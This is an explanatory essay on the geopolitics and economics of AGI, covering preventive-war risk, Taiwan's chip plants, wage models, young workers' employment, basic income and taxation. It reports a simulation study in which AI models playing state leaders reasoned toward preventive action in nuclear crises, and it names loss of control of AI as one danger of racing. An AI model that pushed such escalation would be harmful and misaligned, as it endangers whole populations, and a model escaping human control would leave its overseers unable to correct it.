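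Fearon himself doubts that AI will make this possible. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argues that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Experts are divided, and Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes writers on both sides. But a government that suspects its missiles are vulnerable, even wrongly, may decide to launch them early in a crisis.

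Faster weapons and faster analysis would also leave leaders less time to think, and some might hand part of the decision to AI. Several nuclear states have given assurances that they won't. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word, especially a weaker state that was losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. An AI adviser might be calmer than a frightened general, but it might also miss something a person would grasp at once, or fall for a trick by the enemy.

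*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how current AI models behave as leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a shift of power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. One instance of Claude, playing the rising power, called it "my decisive moment". The scenario had told the model that the opportunity might not come again, which makes this less alarming. The result still suggests that a model would agree with worried officials who framed a situation this way.

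### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think a race for AGI would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Taiwan was a possible cause of war long before anyone needed its chips for AI, but the chips raise the value of controlling it.

Taiwan's chip plants also create a commitment problem. Fearon shows that states struggle to bargain over territory that is a source of power, because whoever gains it can use it to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him to stop there, and the two countries fought a destructive war. Fearon adds that this problem arises only when states can't trade the territory in small enough pieces. Taiwan meets this condition because its chip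 industry depends on a few plants and their staff, which can't easily be divided.

An invader might not capture working chip plants in Taiwan, because fighting could wreck them and the engineers could leave. Yet a country falling behind in AI could gain from stopping production. American companies rely heavily on Taiwanese chips, and the United States restricts which ones China can buy. If production stopped, American companies would keep their existing datacentres but lose much of their future chip supply, and the gap between the two countries might stop growing. China would lose heavily in trade. Its leaders would accept that cost only if they believed the alternative was permanent inferiority, the same belief that underlies every other version of preventive war.

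The US restrictions on chips slow China's progress and so preserve more of the American lead, but they also give China less to lose if the plants stop. The Trump administration has loosened them repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That gives China more reason to want the plants kept running, but it gives up some of the lead.

### Three dangers of a race

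Rendall and colleagues see war as one of three dangers in a race to superintelligence. Another is defeat, since at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. The third is that people lose control of the AI. A country that is rushing spends less time on safety, shares less of what it learns and has a reason to loosen restraints, and the least cautious participant may determine the outcome for everyone. Losing control would harm the winner as much as the loser, so beating a rival does not protect a country from it.

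They also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that went with the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, thinks people linked to the United States invented almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which profit when Washington believes that story. If their doubts are right, American efforts to win a race could start one, because China would have to respond.

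This is their most important claim and the hardest to check. A government racing in secret wouldn't say so, so the lack of public statements from a state as closed as China is weak evidence that it isn't racing. According to IAPS, some influential people there seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That supports Rendall and colleagues for now, but one impressive model could change those people's minds.

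*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. The usual reason to race is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that same prospect gives a rival that wants to survive a strong reason to attack before the race is over. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer that neither raced, and each races only because it doesn't trust the other to hold back.

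The objection is strong against a decisive lead but weak against a moderate one. In the worked example, the rival clearly gains when its odds rise from 0.5 to 0.6, yet the other state still prefers peace. A country could therefore sensibly want a moderate lead in AI without expecting anyone to go to war over it. But it would have to know when to stop, and Root (2026) is pessimistic about that in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's game models of a race between the United States and China, cooperation brings the most growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

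### The case for racing

The best-known argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, and feared that a dictatorship that built it first could make its rule permanent. He also thought that racing could make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still lead, while a country two months ahead could not. Once it had a large lead, he argued, the United States could offer its rivals an international agreement on safety.

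This answers part of Rendall and colleagues' argument. If superintelligence is coming anyway, a country that slows down alone still faces the danger of losing control and leaves the decision about safety to others. And if China's leaders still doubt that AI will become so powerful, they have little reason to attack, so the United States might build its lead in peace.

American officials speak more bluntly about losing to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away in AI, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). A week later, the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said America must not lose and promised to act against Chinese people and companies that steal its technology, according to IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026).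 In Congress, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, Brian Mast, and Senator Jim Banks worry that China is eroding the American lead, according to Quaggin's *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy at the White House, makes a milder case. He told Congress in July that America is no longer the only industrial and scientific superpower and can't take its dominance for granted, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). He wants AI at the centre of research, and more than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to this. A country can hold his view without believing that the loser of the race will be ruined, and its rivals have much less to fear from this milder view.

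Rendall and colleagues point out a gap in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either persuade China to accept American terms or disarm it with tolerable losses. He also assumes that Washington would use part of its lead to improve safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Although an American monopoly on superintelligence could help contain a foreign dictator, it could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

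The larger difficulty is that Chinese leaders could apply Bessent's reasoning to their own position and conclude that nothing else would matter once America pulled ahead. The RAND researchers think a preventive attack is unlikely, but they consider it most likely when leaders hold beliefs like this one. Officials who want to race would be safer aiming for the moderate lead that Kratsios describes than for a final victory. Whether a lead can stay moderate depends on how much faster AGI would make its owner's economy grow. Sytsma's model, which produces runaway gaps, assumes that AGI can do all the work that people do.

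## What happens to jobs and wages

If AGI can do all the work that people do, most national income will probably go to whoever owns the machines. Wages might still rise, and in some economic models they do, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

### Four ways to add machines

Suppose an economy has one unit of labour, *L*, and its stock of machines, *K*, grows from 1 to 100. Employers compete for workers, so the wage equals the extra output that a little more labour would produce. How the wage changes then depends on how people and machines combine in production.

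| How machines and people combine | Output formula | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | *KL*/(*K* + *L*) | 0.5 → 0.99 | 0.25 → 0.98 | 50% → 99% |
| Good but imperfect substitutes | (√*K* + √*L*)² | 4 → 121 | 2 → 11 | 50% → 9% |
| Perfect substitutes | *K* + *L* | 2 → 101 | 1 → 1 | 50% → 1% |
| Perfect substitutes on scarce land | *T*^0.3 (*K* + *L*)^0.7, with land *T* fixed at 1 | 1.6 → 25 | 0.57 → 0.18 | 35% → 0.7% |

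Complements are like lorries and drivers. Once every driver has a lorry, another lorry adds almost nothing, and employers bid against each other for drivers. Workers end up with 99% of income, but output only doubles.

With good but imperfect substitutes for labour, the labour share falls to 9%, but the wage rises more than fivefold. With complements, the wage rises only fourfold. Workers can therefore gain more from a small share of income in a fast-growing economy than from nearly all the income in a slow-growing one.

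If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, output grows fiftyfold and wages don't change. If land is also scarce, wages fall by 69% because each worker has to share the same land with 100 machines, while landowners' income rises from 0.49 to 7.6. Better technology could make up for this, but the whole economy would have to become about 3.2 times as productive to bring wages back to where they started.

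In *Transformative AI* (2026), a lecture for the Bank of England, the economist Anton Korinek describes the same change historically. Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck and labour was easy to reproduce. In the industrial age labour became the bottleneck, which is why it has earned so much. AGI would make labour easy to reproduce again.

So far the economy has behaved much more like the top row of the table than the bottom one. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. The models of AGI differ mainly in how far down the table they predict the economy will move.

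### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy that moves down the table gradually. They break work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a column of figures takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. Production needs every kind of task, so human labor is valuable as long as machines can't do some of them and workers are scarce relative to machines.

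Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, and down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Investment in more machines also pushes wages up, because it makes workers scarcer relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. The next table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with one worker and either 4 or 16 machines.

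| Tasks that machines can do | Wage with 4 machines | Wage with 16 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 4 machines, the wage falls back to 1 when machines can do 80% of tasks, even though only people can do the other 20%. There isn't enough of that work to employ everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and that competition sets everyone's pay. With 16 machines, the wage falls later. Once machines can do every task, more investment doesn't raise the wage.

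Korinek and Suh simulated four futures:

- In business as usual, machines take over a steady 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep pace.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes 5 years and wages collapse after about 3.
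- In the last scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of stubborn tasks. Wages collapse, but recover from about year 9, once investors have built enough machines to make people scarce again.

With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, a worker's pay starts at about 1.4 and falls to 0.5, a loss of almost two-thirds. The dates are much less informative, because the 5- and 20-year figures come from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. A slump that ends in year 9 would be far shorter than the wage stagnation of early industrial Britain, but long enough for people to lose their homes.

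Korinek and Suh argue that if machines can do every basic task, they can also do any new jobs that appear, because new jobs recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, typing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. Their argument seems right about AGI as they define it. The long record of technology creating new jobs, which is the usual reply to forecasts like these, is therefore only weak comfort, because earlier machines never came close to doing every task.

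Some extensions of the model change the outlook for wages. If scarce minerals account for 10% of production, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If AI also speeds up research, everyone's pay rises. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

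### Paid what the computers would cost

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about pay. He assumes that AI can do any work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which doesn't have to. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

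People still earn something, because computing power isn't free. Suppose the computers needed to do a translator's job could otherwise produce $30,000 worth of goods a year. Hiring the translator frees those computers, so an employer would pay up to $30,000 but no more. The same ceiling applies to supplementary work, since an employer would automate a waiter's job if the waiter cost more than the equivalent computing. As computing power grows, output grows but wages don't, so the labour share of income goes to zero.

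Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy nobody does this, so workers as a group must already earn at least that much in the AGI economy.

He acknowledges that this fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI companies for farmland. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, as they do in the land example above, from about 1.1 to 7.8, but this doesn't help a worker who rents.

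Workers lose most of their pay in Korinek and Suh's model but not in Restrepo's, largely because the two models assume different starting economies. Restrepo's has no machines before AGI, while in Korinek and Suh's, machines already do about 61% of tasks, so the starting wage includes everything those machines add to a worker's output. A group that left for a zone without AI today would want tractors, lorries and buildings, and would have to pay as much for them as an AI company would. Korinek and Suh's comparison is therefore the relevant one for someone earning a wage in 2026.

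In Restrepo's account, the transition depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate a job only when it becomes worthwhile. Total wages rise throughout, and people have time to move between jobs. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, companies automate a job as soon as someone works out how. Pay in that occupation can then drop suddenly. People whose work AI can't yet do earn large premiums until AI can do it too.

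Some evidence suggests that computing power is scarce now. In June 2026 Patel pointed out in a podcast that the H100, a popular Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. This scarcity suggests a smoother transition for now, but one breakthrough that let AI use far less computing power could quickly change that.

### Does labour's share go to zero?

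Trammell and Patel are more interested in who gets the income. They argue that extra capital is worth little without more workers to use it, just as a third hammer is nearly useless to someone with two hands. So when rich people accumulate more capital, they drive down the return on it and drive up wages, which has kept capital's share of income between 20% and 40% in rich countries. If robots can swing the hammers and build more robots, this limit on capital's share disappears. Trammell and Patel assume that AI will eventually make capital a true substitute for labour, and conclude that capital's share will approach 100%.

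The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way but disputes that it must reach 100%. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital keeps growing forever relative to labour. For capital to keep growing, each new machine has to earn enough to cover wear, the value it loses when a better model comes out, and a return for the investor. Fast progress in AI makes machines better substitutes for people, but it also makes them more expensive to own because last year's chips lose value sooner.

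The economy of good but imperfect substitutes illustrates this. An extra machine adds 2 units of output when there is one machine, 1.25 when there are 16, and 1.1 when there are 100. If investors need 1.25 to break even, they stop adding machines at 16. Output is then 25, the wage is 5, and labour's share is 20%. If investors would accept less than 1, they keep adding machines indefinitely, and labour's share falls towards zero.

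Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel move too quickly from "high" to "100%". But in this example workers are better off if he is wrong, because they earn 11 when investment reaches 100 machines and only 5 when it stops at 16, although their share is smaller with 100 machines. Albrecht also overstates his case when he says labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. In the simple version, a worker still produces and earns as much as one machine.

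Wages could be good, flat or terrible even if labour's share of income fell close to zero. That share is a better guide to power, and to how much people would depend on taxes and transfers, than to what a day's work would buy.

### Work that people want from people

All these models treat labour as a way of making something, but sometimes the person is part of what the customer is buying, and a machine can't replace that. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects such work to grow into a large "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He assumes that AI will make ordinary goods very cheap and that people will spend the savings on things they value more as they get richer.

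Workers have shifted between industries before. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Research that Imas cites attributes over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on services that involve human contact. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for services such as restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs, or about three in ten, in industries where human contact matters more.

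He and his colleagues also ran an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made with AI. Bidders seem to have thought anyone could reproduce the AI print. Because the experiment only tested art, it is weak evidence about whether a patient would pay extra for a human nurse.

Restrepo doubts that many people would. He imagines an AI doctor that uses vast computing power to diagnose patients, and asks whether a parent would keep a sick child away from it because it lacked "the human touch". Few parents would, but the example suits his argument unusually well because they want a cure above all, whereas someone choosing a bar or a wedding singer may want the human touch itself.

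Trammell has a stronger objection. He imagines an economist in Mongolia centuries ago who wonders what people will buy once machines can make everything. The economist knows about horses, yogurt, tents and singers, and might reasonably predict that people will soon have enough of the first three and spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented cars, films and telephones, and the share of income that goes to singers is still close to zero. Rich people have bought more human services than poor people since the Dark Ages, but people have kept spending their extra money on new machine-made products. AI that speeds up invention would lead to even more of these products.

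Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. A doctor spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. If AI takes over that work and patients still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person, the doctor keeps a job, and many other occupations could survive in the same way. This conclusion suits his employer, Google DeepMind, where he is director of AGI economics. But he concedes that labour's overall share of income may shrink, and says that nobody has good data on how much people would pay to keep a human involved.

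Suppose 100 people earn 1 unit each. Machines then take over everything except human-made services, and total spending rises from 100 to 1,000. If people spend 10% of it on those services, the 100 workers share 100 units and earn what they did before. At 20% their pay doubles, and at 5% it halves. In general, pay rises if the share of spending that goes to human-made services, multiplied by the factor by which total spending grows, is more than one. The more the economy grows, the weaker the preference for human-made services can be for Imas's argument to hold. Trammell could accept that singers' share of spending stays tiny and still expect singers to be rich, provided that not everyone has to become a singer.

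Korinek's list of lasting human work is shorter than Imas's. It consists of authentic human connection, sport and the arts, religion, and the oversight of AI. He treats trust in human experts and laws that require a person to do the work as temporary barriers to automation. Much of what doctors and lawyers do today is probably protected only by these temporary barriers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

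The best-known evidence on how AI has affected employment so far comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any given month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compare employment in the more and less exposed occupations for workers of different ages.

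Researchers found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Young workers have done much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

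The details fit fairly well with AI being the cause. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use AI to help them work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. AI seems to be substituting for some workers while complementing others.

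Critics have suggested other causes, most commonly interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and made companies more careful about hiring. The Stanford team replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that higher rates affect employment generally but don't explain why entry-level workers in exposed jobs suffered most. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

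The researchers themselves raise other objections that are harder to dismiss. Exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, although by November 2022 the exposed ones had returned to about their earlier relative position. The gap also shrinks when the researchers account for education. This could mean that graduates are having a few bad years for unrelated reasons, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records, which include few very small firms and overrepresent exposed jobs.

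Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably did cause a good part of it, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates or remote work would hurt young people most in the occupations where AI does the work itself. The true national figure is probably smaller than 19%.

They also found that employers have hired fewer people and left base pay unchanged. In Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, wages change and everyone keeps a job. But employers seldom cut pay, so the first effect of cheaper machines may be fewer job openings, which wage statistics will be slow to reflect.

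### Layoffs and unemployment

Unemployment figures can miss people who lose a job to a machine and then find a worse-paid one. On Patel's podcast, Imas described research on American telephone operators replaced by automatic exchanges between about 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but it often paid less. Imas thinks gradual displacement like this could be among the worst outcomes politically, because governments respond to a sudden jump in unemployment but tend to overlook people who slowly become poorer.

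Layoff counts miss most of what the Stanford team found, though they look reassuring. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 American job cuts that companies blamed on AI, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs building datacentres (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The cuts go back to May 2023, and only about 1,200 came in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The total since May 2023 averages about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a normal month.

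The count could be too high or too low. A chief executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, and no company announces the graduates it has decided not to hire. The construction jobs also do not make up for the losses, because a graphic designer who is laid off is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas, and the work ends when the datacentre is finished.

Goldman's analysts said in August that AI's effects were still limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October they saw the effects spreading from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over who lose their jobs to AI are affected most, and take about five weeks longer to find a new one. Young people, meanwhile, have more trouble getting into exposed occupations.

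National figures show no crisis. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000, but that unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million over the year, while the labour force shrank by 1 million. Employment therefore barely changed, and may have fallen slightly, even though the unemployment rate dropped.

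Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before. Blaming AI for this would be a mistake, because inflation has many causes, and an ageing population and lower immigration explain much of the shrinking workforce. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should be rising.

### What these figures can tell us about AGI

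Low unemployment today is only weak evidence about how AGI will affect workers, because the pessimistic models predict it too. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's formula, wages are well above their starting point when machines can do half of all tasks, and with enough investment they peak shortly before collapsing. Extrapolating from earlier wages would therefore miss the collapse.

There is no case of full automation to study yet. Trammell points out that even in computers and electronics in the United States, only about half of the value goes to capital once you count the work that went into the parts and machines, and this share has been stable. People still design the chips, build the factories and mine the metals. The models in which wages collapse describe an economy where none of this work requires people.

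The timing of job losses could also be misleading. Goldman's Joseph Briggs forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 15 million Americans, and finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that pattern holds, several years of postponed cuts could arrive together in the next recession. They would look like an effect of the recession at first, and economists could only tell the difference later, when the jobs didn't come back.

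Current data can still test parts of the argument. The Stanford results show that AI can substitute for beginners while complementing senior workers, so a single national figure for AI's effect on jobs can hide the difference between the two groups. Payroll records could also show whether the beginners' disadvantage spreads to older workers as AI improves. If it reached people in their thirties, experience would be protecting workers less, and Korinek and Suh's model would look more relevant than it does now.

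Two other measurements would help more than another month of unemployment figures. One is the pay of people who leave exposed occupations, tracked for several years, since the telephone operators' losses would never have appeared in an unemployment rate. The other is the survey that Imas wants, which researchers could run now, without waiting for AGI. They would offer people the same service with and without a human and record what they would pay for the difference.

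## Whether the gains would be shared, within and between countries

Median personal income in the United States is about $45,000 a year. A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Paying half the median, $22,500, to each of about 267 million adults would cost $6 trillion a year, or about 20% of national output. Federal taxes now raise about 17%. If output grew fivefold and the payment only kept up with prices, it would cost 4% of output, a smaller share than Social Security pensions cost today.

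The net cost would be less than 20% of economic output, because people with jobs would return much of the money in higher taxes. At 4%, the payment would reduce inequality less than it seems to. The economy would be producing about $570,000 per adult, and people living on $22,500 could afford whatever machines make cheaply but would be outbid for houses. If the payment grew with the economy, each adult would get $112,500 and the cost would still be 20%.

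Collecting the money for a basic income could be harder than affording one. Suppose output is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. The government takes 30% of wages and 20% of owners' income, a total of 26. AI then raises output to 500, and labour's share falls to 1%. At the same tax rates, the government would collect about 100, enough for today's spending and the basic income twice over. But if owners moved profits abroad or won exemptions until they paid only 5%, it would again collect about 26 and have far more people to support.

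Redistribution would be hardest to fund before the growth arrives. In his June interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel worried that AI might be good enough to replace many workers but barely cheaper than they are, leaving little extra wealth to share. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely to last, since AI that could do so many jobs should also make the economy grow quickly. Even in that case, if a fifth of adults lost their jobs, paying each of them $22,500 would cost under 4% of output. Patel's political point is harder to answer, because a programmer who used to earn $200,000 would find the payment far too small, and people working full time for less than that would resent a bigger one.

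### Keeping people in work

Amodei's June 2026 proposals begin with better tracking of job losses, then measures to slow them. Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. If a bookkeeper on $60,000 became a receptionist on $40,000, insurance that covered half the loss would add $10,000 a year. The United States offered this to workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign competition, but closed the scheme to new applicants in 2022. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the scheme paid for itself. Wage insurance would be little use if AI could do nearly everything, because there would be few other jobs for people to take.

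Amodei would also give employers tax breaks for keeping staff. Germany does something similar in recessions, paying part of people's wages while they work shorter hours. That works when a slump is temporary, but if the work never comes back, the government could spend years paying people to do what a machine does for less. The tax breaks also wouldn't help the young people in the Stanford payroll study, whose employment fell mostly because employers didn't hire them. Amodei accepts some waste, since he expects AI's productivity gains to offset it.

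Anthropic arranges its measures in tiers, so that each gives time to judge whether the next is necessary. It wants the rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. This approach may be too slow, however. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. A legislature that waited for unemployment figures before debating the next tier would probably act after most of that year had passed, so the later tiers should be passed in advance and take effect when unemployment reaches a set rate.

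### Cash from the government

In July Imas and his Google DeepMind colleague Julian Jacobs compared eleven policies. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judge each by four criteria:

- welfare, including how well it protects people from shocks
- agency, meaning how much say it leaves people over their lives and their government
- durability, or whether it would still work if AI developed differently from what its designers expected
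- feasibility, or whether a government could put it into practice

These criteria often conflict. Cheques are easy to send but give recipients no power over the sender. Giving everyone a share of the economy's capital would give people more agency, but it would take much longer.

A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated, multi-agent method to assess 24 policies and recommends phasing in support built around a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings instead of taxing them. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a taper of 50%, someone who earns nothing receives $20,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives $10,000, and payments stop at earnings of $40,000. Spending rises automatically as people lose work, so the government doesn't need to predict how far AI will advance or identify whose jobs it took. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who studied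 government budgets under four AI scenarios, also see particular value in policies that work in all of them. The recommendation seems sensible, but an automated method can't show how a policy would perform after AGI, because nobody can observe that yet.

Governments and charities have tested cash payments extensively. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 American pilots of regular, unconditional cash over the past decade, in 40 states and the District of Columbia. One of the largest, which Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. That gives a little support to conservatives who fear dependence, as in AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026). But working less matters mainly while the economy needs people's work.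 Pilots can't show whether voters would keep paying for decades, because pilots have outside funding and a known end date.

Some conservatives prefer cash with conditions. A white paper from the American Idea Foundation proposes pilots that tie help to work. Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, has promoted it. In *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That*, Santens (2026) objects that these pilots would control what people buy, set rules for their behaviour and check on them weekly. Santens campaigns for a basic income and is not a neutral source. Still, requiring people to look for work makes little sense if AGI has removed most of the work.

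On the left, *Backing for UBI Is Growing* (Polychroniou, 2026) supports a basic income but warns that libertarian versions would typically replace public services with cash, which could leave someone with an expensive illness worse off. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, has suggested taxing wealth to pay for childcare, elder care and health care. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, doubts that AI calls for new forms of support. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, ill or caring for someone, and rich countries already know how to support such people. He is right that the systems for doing this exist, but they rely heavily on taxing the people who do work.

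Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects both basic income and citizens' capital because they accept the loss of work too readily. It calls on governments to steer AI towards improving jobs and to create new jobs where millions disappear. This is a good plan for the transition, when policy can still influence which tasks firms automate. After AGI, many of those new jobs would exist only because the government paid for them, though some people might well prefer such a job to a cheque.

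### What a government could still tax

The main taxes might stop raising enough revenue, one after another. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on wages to lose importance first, as labour's share of income falls. Consumption taxes could then replace them, because people would still buy most of what the economy produces. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources, for instance to build more datacentres. If output is 500, a 10% consumption tax raises 40 when people consume 400, but only 5 when they consume 50. In the second case, the government would have to tax capital.

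| Tax on | Main attraction | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employers already collect it | The revenue disappears along with the wages |
| Consumption | Sellers already collect it, and it leaves investment alone | It misses whatever owners or AI systems reinvest |
| Profits and capital gains | They would be most of national income | Companies move profits abroad, and shareholders put off selling |
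| Land | Nobody can move it | Landowners vote, and the rents may be too small to pay for everything |
| Computing | Large datacentres are few and hard to hide | Firms run their AI in another country |

Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. Patel pointed out that taxes tend to rise over time. Income tax started low and now takes 40% or more from some Americans, and investors who expected a tax on capital to rise in the same way might build less. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale. AI companies bill customers by the token, which is a fragment of text. This surcharge is harder to escape by moving a head office, but a firm that ran a downloaded model on its own machines would buy nothing and so might not pay it. Taxing companies, capital gains and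 AI use at low rates looks safer than relying on any one of these taxes, particularly while nobody knows how quickly wages will shrink.

### A payment or a stake

Imas worries about leaving people dependent on a government cheque, because "it really matters who's in power". Without wages, which don't depend on who wins an election, people would have to trust every future government to keep paying them. Altman has moved in the same direction. He no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough by themselves, Knight reports, and wants people to own part of AI's wealth or computing power.

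In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) order the proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. With a basic income, citizens control that capital only through their votes. With a public wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote at company meetings and still collect dividends if the company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly. "Kill switches" would give citizens the most control by letting them shut down machines they own, much as workers can now go on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done wrong, but it shows how little control an ordinary shareholder has.

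History gives some support to the idea that a stake is harder to take away. Alaska invests part of its oil income in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. But Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal. Britain opened investment accounts for children born from September 2002. A new government ended the scheme for babies born from 2011, but about six million older children kept their accounts.

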